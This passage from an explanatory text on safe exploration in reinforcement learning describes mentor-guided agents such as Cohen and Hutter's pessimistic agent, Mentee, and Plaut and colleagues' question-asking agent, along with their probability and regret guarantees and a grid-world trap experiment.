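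Let w be the prior weight of the true environment and c × w the prior weight of the punishing one. The guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w). With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99 percent probability requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the weight of the true environment can grow. An agent this pessimistic would go through the gate only if its mentor did so on its behalf.

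Cohen and colleagues propose a less cautious agent, Mentee, which takes Bayes-optimal actions but leaves exploration to a mentor. With a bounded horizon, it too eventually matches the mentor and defers less and less. They tested it on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred in about 7 percent of steps. Its guarantee does not cover its own actions, so it may still enter a trap after drawing the wrong conclusion from its observations.

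These agents learn from what the mentor does. A mentor who only vetoes dangerous actions may be less useful. This is because people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions for being complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger, as Cohen and colleagues note.

Plaut and colleagues prove that asking a mentor for help can also work with infinitely many states. Their agent asks when its current state is far from any in which it has already seen the relevant action, and it assumes that what is right in one state is nearly right in similar ones. If n numbers describe a state, both the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions after T steps grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, this growth term is about 3 percent of T when n = 1 and 53 percent when n = 10, before constants and logarithmic factors. The agent must also measure the distance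 between states perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues describe doing this in practice as a major open problem.

In the online discussion of the theorem on destruction, a co-author argued that a mentor can help a Bayes-optimal agent too, by guiding it towards situations where learning is less dangerous. Parents do this when they arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck.

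A reader asked for a guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality that did not just amount to maximising expected reward. The author could offer only the guarantee of matching a mentor. The reader then suggested comparing the agent with the best strategy in a limited class that excludes strategies with the right answer built in, but could not find such a class. Even the class of polynomial-time strategies includes one that picks the right answer by luck.
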